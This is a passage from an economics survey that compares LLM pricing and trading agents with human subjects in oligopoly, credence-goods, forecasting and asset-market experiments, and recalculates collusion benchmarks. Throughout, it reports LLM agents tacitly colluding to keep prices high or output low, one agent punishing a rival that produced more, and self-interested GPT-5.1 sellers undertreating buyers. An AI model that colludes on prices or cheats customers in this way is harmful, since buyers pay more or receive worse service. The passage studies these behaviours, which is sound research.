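Q-learning is an older method in which a program learns the value of each price by trial and error. Pairs that included a Q-learning program never met the 5% criterion, so Keppo and colleagues report the lower of their two prices in the last round. They classify both kinds of pair as low collusion and the pairs with unequal data as medium collusion. But prices in the pairs with a Q-learning program were at least as high as in those with unequal data. The ranking therefore reflects whether the two prices moved close together, though how high they were matters more to buyers.

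The difference between patient and myopic pairs is a clear treatment effect in the direction theory predicts. It suggests that models can respond to the value of the future when the prompt states it as an extreme number, although GPT-4 did not respond to the vaguer sentence that Fish and colleagues used.

Much of the elevation in the intermediate prices can arise without collusion, although it looks like a weakened form of it. Suppose a patient seller faces a rival that always chooses the most profitable price for the current round. The demand formula implies that the patient seller does best by holding its price at about 1.64, and the rival's best reply is then about 1.55. The average is about 8% above Nash, although neither firm threatens or rewards the other. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the myopic one at 1.60. The pairs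 with unequal data behaved similarly. In the example run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the other charged 1.55, close to its best reply of 1.53.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the high prices in the pairs with unequal models to the larger model leading and the smaller one following. The example run fits this explanation, but they did not test whether changing the larger model's behaviour would change the smaller one's. These pairs also took much longer to agree, averaging 458 rounds instead of 195.

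Keppo and colleagues then repeated the main conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57% above Nash and well above the joint monopoly price. If both firms charged that price, each would earn about 24, barely more than the 22.3 it would earn at Nash. Pairing a patient agent with a myopic one lowered the average to 2.00, which the researchers count as weaker collusion. But if both firms charged 2.00, each would earn about 33, almost the full monopoly profit, so mixing the sellers probably made the pair a more effective cartel in this case.

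Two myopic GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.05, almost the unit cost, and so earned about a tenth of the Nash profit. A seller that cares only about current profit should charge much more. GPT-5-mini agents with an added instruction to avoid collusion charged similarly low prices in three of the four conditions. The instruction clearly works on this model, but no firm would want to use agents that forgo nearly all of its profit. Garra's milder warning, that someone was monitoring the market, reduced the index from 0.57 to 0.24 for DeepSeek-V3.1 agents with the profit prompt.

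### Adding sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They reported price elevations of 36%, 11% and 3%, all measured from 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. Measured this way, collusion appears to peak at three sellers and almost disappear at five. But in this market the Nash price falls as sellers enter, while the joint monopoly price rises because fewer people prefer to buy nothing when they have more choice. The table therefore uses benchmarks for the actual number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula, and adds the index for students in Horstmann's price-setting experiment.

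| Sellers | Nash price | Joint monopoly price | Agents' price | Published elevation | Agents' index | Students' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 (lowest price) | 3% | at least 0.26 | – |

With five sellers, prices were at least 15% above the relevant Nash price, not 3%. These runs never met the stopping rule, and Keppo and colleagues again report the lowest price in the last round, so the true average was probably higher. The rule is harder to meet in larger markets because every pair of sellers must have prices within 5% of each other. Failure to converge therefore doesn't mean that the five agents competed. In theory, with a discount factor of 0.95, grim trigger could sustain the joint monopoly price in all four markets,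 since the minimum discount factor required rises only from 0.39 with two sellers to about 0.62 with five.

Experiments with people show the same decline from two sellers to four or five. The agents' index values for two and four sellers are close to those of Horstmann's students, who also sold slightly different products. But those students colluded far more than most human subjects, and Fonseca and Normann's groups of four that could not communicate hardly colluded at all.

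Without exchanging messages, three agents consistently charged the full monopoly price, with a standard deviation in price of 0.018 across ten runs. This is much rarer among people. Three-firm markets in the earlier literature usually have an index near zero, and even Horstmann's students reached only 0.61.

The three agents may have found the joint monopoly price more easily because it is a round number. In this market, it is exactly 2.00 for three sellers, and agents could settle on that without having worked out that it maximises joint profit. With two sellers, the monopoly price is 1.925, and the agents priced below it. Human experiments have the same weakness when the collusive choice is a conspicuous number, as it was for Horstmann's students. Changing the unit cost or the quality of the products would move the monopoly price away from 2.00 and test whether three agents still find it.

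Results also depend on who the third seller is. Garra added a seller that picked prices at random around 1.47 to a market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The agents' index, measured with benchmarks that allow for this seller, fell to −0.37 with the profit prompt and −0.57 with the undercutting prompt. The random seller did not systematically undercut the agents, but they could not coordinate with it. In Keppo and colleagues' study, the third seller was another copy of the same model with the same instructions. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that three copies of one model may be a poor guide to a market with three different firms.

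Without human subjects in the same experiment, we cannot tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the players rather than the design. The demand curves differ, and the agents played for about 200 rounds with three sellers and 540 with four, compared with 60 for Horstmann's students. Keppo and colleagues' agents also saw only their own profits, while Horstmann's students saw everyone's. Seeing everyone's profits makes markets more competitive in most human experiments.

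These differences may not be the whole explanation. Playing many rounds did not by itself bring people close to the monopoly outcome in the three-firm Cournot markets of Friedman and colleagues. Demand does not seem decisive either. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents built like those of Fish and colleagues keep prices high even when the products are identical and the cheapest seller wins every buyer, although this depends on how the sellers deploy the model.

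The agents' markets also vary less than those of people. Across Keppo and colleagues' ten runs with two patient agents, the standard deviation of the price was equivalent to about 0.06 on the collusion index. It was about six times as large among the silent human duopolies of Fonseca and colleagues. The ten pairs of agents were copies of one model and mostly repeated the same outcome, so more runs would make the average for that model more precise but would not add the variety found among people.

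## LLM agents setting quantities against one another

In Cournot markets, some pairs of LLM agents restrict output as far as a cartel would, while others produce more than the Nash quantity. Each study below used a different market, so each needs its own benchmarks before we can compare its results with the human ones.

### Two firms that produce and invest

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 agents choose each period how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their unit costs. In their two-firm market, the price is 300 divided by total output. Each unit costs 1 to make if the firm invests nothing and 0.50 if it invests the maximum of 15. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm invests 15 and makes 150 units, so the price is 1 and each firm earns (1 − 0.50) × 150 − 15 = 60.

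The agents are not given these formulas. They see their own past decisions, costs and profits, along with total output and the price, and they keep notes as Fish and colleagues' agents did. Each agent is told to maximize profit and encouraged to explore. It is also told that the firm last produced about 150 units at a price of 1 with maximum investment, which are the Nash values.

| The GPT-4 agent's opponent | Runs | Outcome |
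|---|---|---|
| A program that always plays the Nash values | 3 | Nash decisions in every run, after 30 periods on average |
| A program that plays the best reply to the previous period | 3 | Average prices of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 |
| Another GPT-4 agent | 9 | Average prices from about 1.10 to over 1.80 |

The paper's abstract reports prices up to 200% above the Nash level, or triple that level, but its results show prices reaching around 200% of the Nash level, or double.

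Because the price is a constant divided by output, the ratio of output to Nash output is 1 divided by the price. Average prices of 1.10 and 1.80 correspond to ratios of 0.91 and 0.56, compared with 0.89 for human pairs in Huck and colleagues' market. The collusion index is undefined here because there is no joint monopoly output to place at 1. Buyers spend 300 in total whatever the firms produce, so a cartel always gains by producing less.

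Part of the price increase may come from underinvestment rather than restraint in production. Investment fell as low as 80% of the Nash level in some runs. If both firms invested 12 instead of 15, each unit would cost about 0.55, and two firms playing best replies at that cost would reach a price of about 1.11. Underinvestment could therefore explain the bottom of the price range, but not prices of 1.80.

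### Is the restraint deliberate?

In the games against the two programs, GPT-4 reached the best reply when its opponent was predictable. This suggests that GPT-4 agents did not reach high prices simply because they failed to find the most profitable quantity. Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that two GPT-4 agents restrain their quantities as a deliberate strategy. They also found that if both agents had switched to best replies at any point in any run, the market would have returned to Nash, taking three steps on average.

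Two agents choosing quantities at random could also pass this last check, because it describes the market rather than the agents. The best reply is also unusually easy to find. With full investment, a firm's best reply to a rival making q units is √(600q) − q, which is 150 units against a rival making 150, 137 against one making 75, and 142 against one making 225. An agent could therefore do well against almost any opponent by repeating the number in its prompt. Still, the task wasn't trivial, since GPT-4o had the same prompt and reached Nash against the fixed opponent in only two of three runs.

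The prompt gave the agents a number that was already a good answer, and they moved away from it, which makes the high prices in self-play harder to dismiss. When both make 75 units, each earns 97.5, and either could earn about 110 for a period by expanding to 137.

But another explanation requires neither incompetence nor strategy. Two copies of one model with the same instructions may try lower output at the same time. If both go from 150 units to 120, each firm's profit rises from 60 to 75, and an agent that attributes the gain to its own cut will cut again. Against a rival that stays at 150, the same cut lowers profit to about 58, and the agent learns to return to 150. This would produce the same contrast between opponents without any threat of retaliation. Deshpande and Jacobson cite research on older algorithms that reached cooperative outcomes this way.

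Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used Google's Gemini Pro and tested for retaliation by making one firm increase its output. In their market, the price is in effect 15 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Each firm produces 5 units at the Nash equilibrium and 3.75 under joint monopoly. Both agents started at 5, one cut to 4 in round 2, and by round 5 both were at 3.75. Their collusion index rose from 0 to (10 − 9)/(10 − 7.5) = 0.4 in round 2 and to 1 by round 5.

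The researchers then set the rival's output to 5.625 units, and the agent raised its own to 5. This is weak evidence of punishment, because 5 is only slightly more than the 4.69 units that would have maximised its profit for the round. Its next response is more informative, because it went back to 3.75 when the researchers cut the rival's output to 2.5, although 6.25 would have earned it the most in that round. Cooperation broke down as the game approached its known end in round 10, as it tends to among people.

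The prompt may have supplied much of this behaviour. Yao and colleagues print their cooperative prompt only for a different game, where it tells the agent to signal cooperation and punish a rival that exploits it. When they told agents to maximise the current round's profit, play converged to the Nash equilibrium. When they asked only for the highest total profit over all rounds, the agents changed their quantities slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. The experiment shows that a current model can carry out a reward-and-punishment strategy in a Cournot market, but not that it would adopt one unprompted.

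### Dividing two goods

Firms can also avoid competing by each taking a different product, which competition lawyers call market division. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied this with two firms that could both make goods A and B. The price of each good was 100 minus half its total output. One firm could make A for 40 per unit and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. Neither could make more than 100 units in total. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and they could not exchange messages.

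Lin and colleagues measured specialisation with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their mean. The CV ranges from 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both goods to 1 for a firm that makes only one. Some specialisation is normal because of the cost difference. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 46.7 units of its cheaper good and 26.7 of the other, which gives a CV of 10/36.7 = 0.27.

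The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the main results come from GPT-4o. Specialisation exceeded the Nash level in all ten runs with unequal costs and was complete in some. In eight of these runs, each firm settled at roughly 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. When both goods cost the same to make, the agents split each market about evenly.

The paper treats specialisation as collusion, but the typical outcome was good for buyers. At 80 and 5 units, total output of each good is 85. Nash output is 73.3, and a cartel would make 60, all of it at the cheaper firm. The collusion index is therefore

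(73.3 − 85)/(73.3 − 60) = −0.88.

The agents divided the goods between them, but each produced so much of its own good that the price is 57.50, below the Nash price of 63.33. Each firm earns about 1,438 per round, slightly less than the Nash profit of 1,444 and well below the 1,800 it would earn in a cartel. Staying out of the rival's market cost the agents almost nothing. Against a rival making 80 units, the most profitable quantity for the higher-cost firm is 10, and making 5 instead reduces its profit by only 12.50.

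Not every run went this way. In one that Lin and colleagues illustrate, a firm took over one good and learned to restrict output to the monopoly quantity. In another, with equal costs of 50, both firms moved their quantities towards the monopoly level without dividing the market. Specialisation was also less common when agents set prices. In a price-setting variant with two goods and cost-reducing investments, one firm ended up dominating both goods in seven of ten runs, and each firm took one good in only two.

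In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the Cournot experiment with newer models. They rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their Nash levels. Half of the 90 runs without any rules against collusion received the highest rating. Each average below covers 15 runs.

| Firms' models | Average rating |
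|---|---|
| Both Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 |
| Both GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |
| Both Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

Pairs of different models specialised at least as much as pairs of the same model, whereas in price-setting markets mixing models usually brought prices closer to the Nash equilibrium. Production costs may explain the difference. Each firm can see which good it makes more cheaply, so the two can specialise in different goods even if their models behave differently.

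These ratings do not measure prices. Lin and colleagues' typical outcome of 80 and 5 units has a CV of 0.88, more than three times the Nash value, and would count as severe collusion even though buyers pay less than at Nash. *Institutional AI* also reports an average "profit excess" of 26.6, but this figure compares the profit from a whole run with the Nash profit from a single round, so it is not evidence of large cartel profits. Total profit averaged 79,829, or about 27.6 rounds of Nash profit. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the original experiment, the agents earned little more than half of what Nash play would have given them.

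### Five firms

LLM agents seem to differ most from people in the five-firm market. Deshpande and Jacobson set up a market with Nash shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and had GPT-4 run every firm. In three runs, average prices were 12% to 32% above Nash, so output was 0.76 to 0.89 of the Nash level. In a similar six-firm market, average prices were up to 15% above Nash, so output was as low as 0.87 of the Nash level.

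| Players and market | Firms | Output ÷ Nash output | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Huck and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, Deshpande and Jacobson | 2 | 0.56 to 0.91 | Undefined |
| GPT-4o, Lin and colleagues (typical run) | 2 | 1.16 | −0.88 |
| Gemini Pro, Yao and colleagues (round 5) | 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| People, Huck and colleagues | 4 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| People, Huck and colleagues | 5 | 1.05 | −0.11 |
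| GPT-4, Deshpande and Jacobson | 5 | 0.76 to 0.89 | Undefined |

The two-firm rows don't support a general claim that LLM agents collude more or less than people. With five firms, the agents held output well below Nash, while people slightly exceeded it. The direction of the GPT-4 result is fairly secure, since prices were above Nash in all three runs with five firms and all three with six. Underinvestment cannot explain the high prices, because if all five firms invested only 80% of the maximum and otherwise played best replies, the price would rise by less than 3%.

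The market itself is a better explanation. Suppose all five firms cut output by 20% from the Nash level, which raises the price to 1.25. The table compares each firm's gain from this joint cut with the additional gain it could make in one period by cheating.

| Firm's Nash share | Gain from the joint cut | Extra gain from cheating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 45.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 37.5 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
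| 20% | 32.0 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 25.5 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10.6 | 0.9 |

In Huck and colleagues' five-firm market, the same joint cut would give every firm a ratio of 1.7. The four larger firms in the GPT-4 market therefore had much more to gain from restraint, relative to the temptation to cheat, than the human subjects did. Those four produced less than their Nash quantities, while the smallest firm, which had the least reason to hold back, produced more. The difference is even larger with two firms, where the ratio is 9 in the GPT-4 market and 1.3 in the human one.

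If incentives matter more than the number of firms, as Hanaki and Masiliūnas suggest, five people might also hold back output in Deshpande and Jacobson's market. The unequal shares would make this more likely, because they make the market about as concentrated as one with four equal firms. Nobody has tested this market with people, so we can't say how much of the gap is due to the model.

Deshpande and Jacobson interpret the smallest firm's behaviour as free-riding by an agent that knows it is too small to disrupt the others. The firm's profits more than doubled, but this did not require such knowledge, because at a price of 1.12 it would earn four times its Nash profit by selling its usual 50 units.

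They also replaced the agents running the two largest firms with programs that play best replies, and the price fell almost to the Nash level. Much of that fall is mechanical, because the two largest firms, playing best replies, would expand enough to bring the price down to about 1.05 even if the other three kept producing 20% too little. The remaining GPT-4 agents moved closer to their Nash quantities, so they seem to have responded as well.

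The information agents receive may also affect whether they cooperate. Yao and colleagues found that groups larger than two cooperated when each agent saw every rival's output, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. Deshpande and Jacobson's five agents saw only the total and still kept output down. The two studies used different models and prompts, and neither tested enough variations to explain why their results differ.

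### The missing experiment

These experiments also differ from the human ones in other ways. The five-firm result rests on only three runs, in which GPT-4 played every role, while each human market had different people in it. The GPT-4 experiments ended in March 2025. The agents also played 300 periods instead of 25, but length alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since groups of four people in Heidelberg failed to collude in 1,200 rounds.

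An LLM agent also has only an instruction to seek profit, whereas human subjects have money at stake. Yao and colleagues' prompts show how much the wording of that instruction can matter. A researcher who wants to simulate paid subjects has to choose a wording, but none is obviously equivalent to being paid.

The simplest way to settle much of this would be to run current models in Huck and colleagues' exact market, with two, three, four and five identical firms and no investment decision. No published study appears to have done this. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) comes fairly close. It puts DeepSeek-R1 agents in a repeated market with linear demand, but the suppliers in its three-supplier version have different unit costs (15, 20 and 25), which changes both the incentives and the benchmarks.

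The experiment would be cheap to run. It needs 25 rounds per market, the original instructions, several models and many more than six markets of each size. A second version should change the demand and cost figures, because models have probably encountered the original market in their training data and might recall that 33 units is the equilibrium. In some of the two-firm markets, the researchers should also force one firm to raise its output, to see whether the other raises its output in the next round, as people tend to.

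## Market experiments repeated with LLM agents in place of people

Most of the comparisons so far pair an LLM experiment with the most similar human experiment, so differences in design could explain many of the gaps in results, such as the one between Keppo and colleagues' agents and Horstmann's students. A matched replication gives LLM agents the same market, rules and instructions that people had, which removes most of the competing explanations. It also allows a fair test of treatment effects, because each condition has a human counterpart.

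Even when researchers repeat an experiment as closely as possible, some conditions differ. Agents read a prompt instead of looking at a screen, they earn no money, and the researcher has to decide how much of the past they can see. Closely repeating a famous experiment also makes it more likely that the original is in the model's training data and that the model is recalling what the human subjects did.

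### Three sellers who can text one another

Lee and Hoffman (2025), in *How much you talk matters*, had people compete as sellers in groups of three, where whoever named the lowest price made the sale. They probably recruited participants on Amazon MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, since the article lists it as a keyword. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Lee (2020) describes ten silent rounds followed by ten in which the sellers could text one another. Some groups could text before every round, and others only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round.

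In the silent rounds, every group competed until nobody made a profit. Once texting began, every group tried to raise the price, but only those that could text before every round kept it high, and they moved towards the price that maximises joint profit. Groups that could text before every second round did not sustain the increase. Fonseca and Normann's results suggest that less frequent communication can be enough, since their groups of four kept prices high after the chat had ended, although they had first had 24 rounds of it.

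Lee has since repeated the experiment with LLM agents and published the data as Lee (2026), *Bertrand_AI*. The new experiment has six communication conditions and two kinds of group. Mixed groups contain one agent each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while single-model groups contain three separate sessions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the twelve combinations has 20 groups, for a total of 240 groups and 21,600 individual prices. The files also contain every message and the one-sentence reason the agent wrote for each price. The dataset's description includes no results, and there seems to be no published analysis.

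The totals imply that each LLM group played 30 rounds, compared with 20 for the human groups in the working paper. Unless the published human experiment was longer, the LLM groups played 50% more rounds, and a fair comparison would first have to match the silent and texting phases. Lee also reports collecting the data in March and April 2025, but Anthropic did not release even its first Claude 4 models until May 2025. March and April 2026 would fit the dataset's publication on 8 May 2026. Until Lee corrects the dates or the model name, it is uncertain which Claude model set the prices.

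The data could still answer questions that the pricing studies left open, such as whether three LLM agents that cannot talk to each other also compete away their profits. Every human group did. If LLM groups kept prices well above cost under the same rules, they would fail to match the human level, and a difference in demand could not explain the gap.

Varying how often subjects can text is a harder test. A model that colludes whenever it can talk would match the people who texted before every round, and a researcher who ran only that condition would call it a success. To match the treatment effect, the model would also have to lose control of the price when it could text only every second round. It may well keep control, because an agent whose prompt includes old messages can reread an agreement in every round, whereas people have to trust that the others still mean it.

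The contrast between mixed and single-model groups will be harder to interpret. All the single-model groups use Gemini, so if mixed groups charge less, the cause could be the mixture, or Claude or GPT-4o could charge less whichever models they are grouped with. Adding some groups of three Claude agents and others of three GPT-4o agents would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Changing the rules of the market

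The most detailed test of treatment effects so far comes from markets for credence goods, services such as car repairs whose buyers cannot tell what they needed even afterwards. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 agents to repeat a market experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had run with people in 2011. Four sellers compete for four buyers over 16 rounds. Each buyer has a small or a large problem with equal probability and gains 10 if a seller solves it. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Each seller posts a price for each treatment. Each buyer then either picks a seller or earns 1.6 by staying out of the market.

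Only the seller knows which problem the buyer has, so it can cheat by giving the cheap treatment to someone who needs the expensive one (undertreatment) or by charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one (overcharging). Two safeguards might help. With verifiability, buyers can see which treatment they received, so the seller cannot overcharge them. With reputation, buyers can recognise a seller from one round to the next.

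With neither safeguard, agents whose prompt gave them no particular objective traded at an average price of 4.66, compared with 5.35 for people. Trade was also much more concentrated among the agents. A seller with any customers had about 3.0 of the four buyers on average, compared with 1.5 in the human markets. With verifiability alone, the price gap widened, with agents averaging 2.70 and people 5.19.

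The human and LLM experiments paid idle sellers differently, which affects these prices. Human sellers received 1.6 for a round without customers, while LLM sellers received nothing. A person who served one buyer at a margin of 1 would have earned more by serving no one, so human prices had a higher floor. The floor might explain a difference of about one unit, which would account for the first gap but not the second. Erlei and Meub expect the effect to be limited because their agents often ignored outside options, but this doesn't show whether the human sellers ignored them too.

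The same payment distorts the published comparison of efficiency, the share of the possible gain from trade that a market achieves. Perfect treatment would produce a total income of 24 per round. The published scores for people treat an income of 12.8 as zero efficiency, which is what eight idle players would have received. The scores for agents use 6.4, which is what four idle buyers would have received. The table below uses 6.4 for both and excludes what idle human sellers were paid.

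| Safeguards | People | GPT-5.1, no stated objective | GPT-5.1, told to maximise own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Reputation | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Verifiability | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The published scores in the first row are 0.13 and 0.47, and the correction shrinks that human disadvantage by more than a third. The treatment effects still differ between people and agents. Verifiability helped people whether or not they could recognise sellers, but it hurt the agents with no stated objective in both cases. Reputation helped people slightly, helped those agents a great deal, and removed most of the self-interested agents' gains when there was no verifiability. In the bottom row, people and agents without an objective have the same score, so a researcher who tested only that market would have found that the agents matched people's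 scores very closely.

Verifiability probably failed because GPT-5.1 buyers looked mainly at how low the prices were, when they should have compared the seller's margins. Prices of 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one give the seller a margin of 1 on either, so the seller has no reason to cheat. Prices of 3 and 5 give a margin of 1 on the cheap treatment and a loss on the expensive one, so the buyer should expect the cheap treatment whatever the problem. The buyers drove self-interested sellers' prices down to about 3 for the cheap treatment and less than 6 for the expensive one, and those sellers then undertreated nearly everyone with a large problem.

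A sentence in the prompt changed the sellers' honesty far more than either safeguard did. Sellers told to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer undertreated at most 5% of buyers with large problems. With both safeguards, these sellers charged an average price of 5.78, close to the human price of 5.58, but they undertreated only 2% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Choosing the prompt by matching prices would therefore have produced sellers far more honest than people.

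LLM agents did better in a forecasting experiment. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a 2009 study by Heemeijer and colleagues in which six people forecast a price for 50 periods and earned more the closer they came. The forecasts themselves determine the price, in one of two ways. Apart from a little random noise, the price is

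(20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

in a market with positive feedback, and

(20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

in a market with negative feedback. The first resembles a stock market, where people who expect a high price buy and push it up. The second resembles farming, where producers who expect a high price grow more and push it down. Both markets are in equilibrium at 60. If everyone forecasts 70, however, the price is about 69.5 with positive feedback and 50.5 with negative feedback. The first group's mistake almost comes true, while the second group finds out immediately.

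People follow price trends in markets with positive feedback but not in markets with negative feedback. Heemeijer and colleagues measured how far a forecaster extrapolates the latest price change, on a scale where 1 means expecting the whole change to happen again. The human average was 0.67 with positive feedback and 0 with negative feedback. On this one measure of strategy, GPT-4 was close to the human average in both markets, so it also roughly reproduced the treatment effect. GPT-3.5 also followed trends only with positive feedback, but more strongly than people did.

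GPT-4 matched the resulting prices less well. With negative feedback, human markets usually settled within 10 periods and GPT-4's within 10 to 15. With positive feedback, human prices swung widely and some never settled, whereas GPT-4's soon settled slightly above 60. An economist relying on GPT-4 would therefore have underestimated how much instability positive feedback causes.

The match also depended on how many of its own earlier answers, with the reasoning, each agent could reread. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues varied this number while showing every agent the full history of prices. GPT-4 settled down in both markets when it could reread three or more answers, but in neither when it could reread only one. Researchers need human data to tell which setting is right, and they would have none for a market that nobody has tested with people.

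GPT-3.5 produced one price bubble that rose and then collapsed, as human bubbles do, but the turning point looks accidental because no agent had decided that the price was too high. The rise stopped when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the price to keep rising. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute this mismatch between the forecast and the written expectation to randomness in how the model generates its answers.

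### How close agents come to the textbook

Asset markets provide the strongest evidence that LLM agents play closer to economic theory than people do. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a design from earlier human experiments, in which traders buy and sell a share for 30 rounds. The share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each round with equal probability, cash earns 5% interest, and each share is redeemed for 14 at the end. The share is worth 14 in every round, because its average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 in cash. People still tend to bid the price far above 14 before it crashes.

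Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six models, using 20 copies of the model in each market. The table shows their squared errors as a typical distance from 14.

| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 | Correlation with the average human price path |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | −0.40 |
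| Mistral Large | 2.4 | −0.11 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | – |

Henning and colleagues classify Grok-2, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large as closest to human behaviour because their prices rose into something like a bubble. That classification is generous, since even GPT-3.5's prices were typically only a quarter as far from 14 as the human average and never crashed, and Mistral Large's price path was slightly negatively correlated with the human one. None of the six models reached a level match, and the experiment can't test treatment effects because it had only one set of rules.

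Time pressure may explain part of the human error. People had 20 seconds to enter their orders and 30 seconds to make forecasts, and they also chose between lotteries in every round. The agents had no time limit and no lottery task. They could also reread, in every round, the warning that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might lose money.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) repeated a herding experiment with LLM agents. Traders act in turn, each seeing the earlier trades and a private hint about an asset's value, and they herd when they ignore the hint and follow the crowd. Here too, the LLM agents made rational choices more often than people did, and they relied mainly on their own hints.

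Newer models make it harder to generalise. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) used 15 LLMs to repeat a 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues that had produced large bubbles among people. The price follows the positive-feedback formula above without the noise, but the six participants must forecast one period further ahead. The asset's fundamental value is again 60, which participants can calculate from the dividend of 3 and the interest rate of 5%. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods. Some advanced models kept the price at its fundamental value. Some weaker ones formed no bubbles but did not behave as theory predicts, and others produced bubbles much like the human ones.

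Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models with human-like bubbles may be better surrogates for people than the perfectly rational forecasters of standard theory. That is easy to achieve in a market where people are known to be irrational. The 15 models produce markets that range from calm to manic, so at least one is likely to resemble almost any human result, but identifying it requires the human data. A better test would be to choose a model using this experiment and then see whether it predicts what people do in a different one.

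Agents can also fail to reach a textbook outcome that people reach easily. In 1962 Vernon Smith showed that when a handful of people call out offers to buy and sell, they soon trade at the price where supply equals demand, although none of them knows that price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats his double auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each trader can exchange one unit per round and knows only its own price limit, which is between $0.75 and $3.25. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades. The researchers ran ten markets of five rounds with each of three models. In the table, dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

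| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 0.72 |

By the last round, human prices were typically 7 cents from equilibrium and Gemini's were 56 cents away. Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, improved steadily as people did. Its price dispersion fell by 58% over the five rounds, compared with 70% for people, so it learned at roughly the human rate, but its prices remained much more dispersed. The human figures come from a single session, but Smith's result is among the most reliable in experimental economics. Struski and colleagues also cite a 2024 replication by Jia and Yuan in which LLM agents failed to reach equilibrium.

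The agents lost trades by haggling. Most of them improved on the best standing offer by a single cent, and GPT-5.4 usually refused to accept an offer until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. Each round allowed 300 turns, assigned to traders at random. Closing a $1 gap one cent at a time takes 100 successful offers, and the next pair must then start again. Smith's subjects had a time limit instead of a turn limit, so part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers converted time into turns. They acknowledge that a higher limit could allow more trades. However, a person who saw the round running out would probably have made bigger concessions, which GPT-5.4 rarely did.

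These results affect how to interpret high prices in the oligopoly experiments. Struski and colleagues point out that a price above the competitive level is evidence of collusion only if agents that are not colluding would reach that level. Their own agents often priced above or below it, with last-round averages of $2.24 for Gemini and $1.82 for GPT-5.4. The better oligopoly studies partly address this objection. Fish and colleagues selected a model that could find the best price when it had no rival, and Deshpande and Jacobson showed that GPT-4 reached the Nash outcome against predictable opponents. Neither check shows what two agents would do if both tried to compete and kept adapting to each other.

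In Henning's asset market, a trader can calculate the textbook price by dividing 0.7 by 0.05, and every agent has both numbers in its prompt. In Smith's double auction, no trader knows enough to calculate the $2.00 price, which emerges only if traders make concessions to one another. The results would fit models that are good at solving a stated problem and less good at adjusting to other traders, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. The bubbles in *Machine Spirits* are also a partial exception, because those agents had the numbers they needed too.

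### Variety among agents

The replications show more consistently that copies of one model usually vary less than people do. In some markets, this changes the outcome for everyone.

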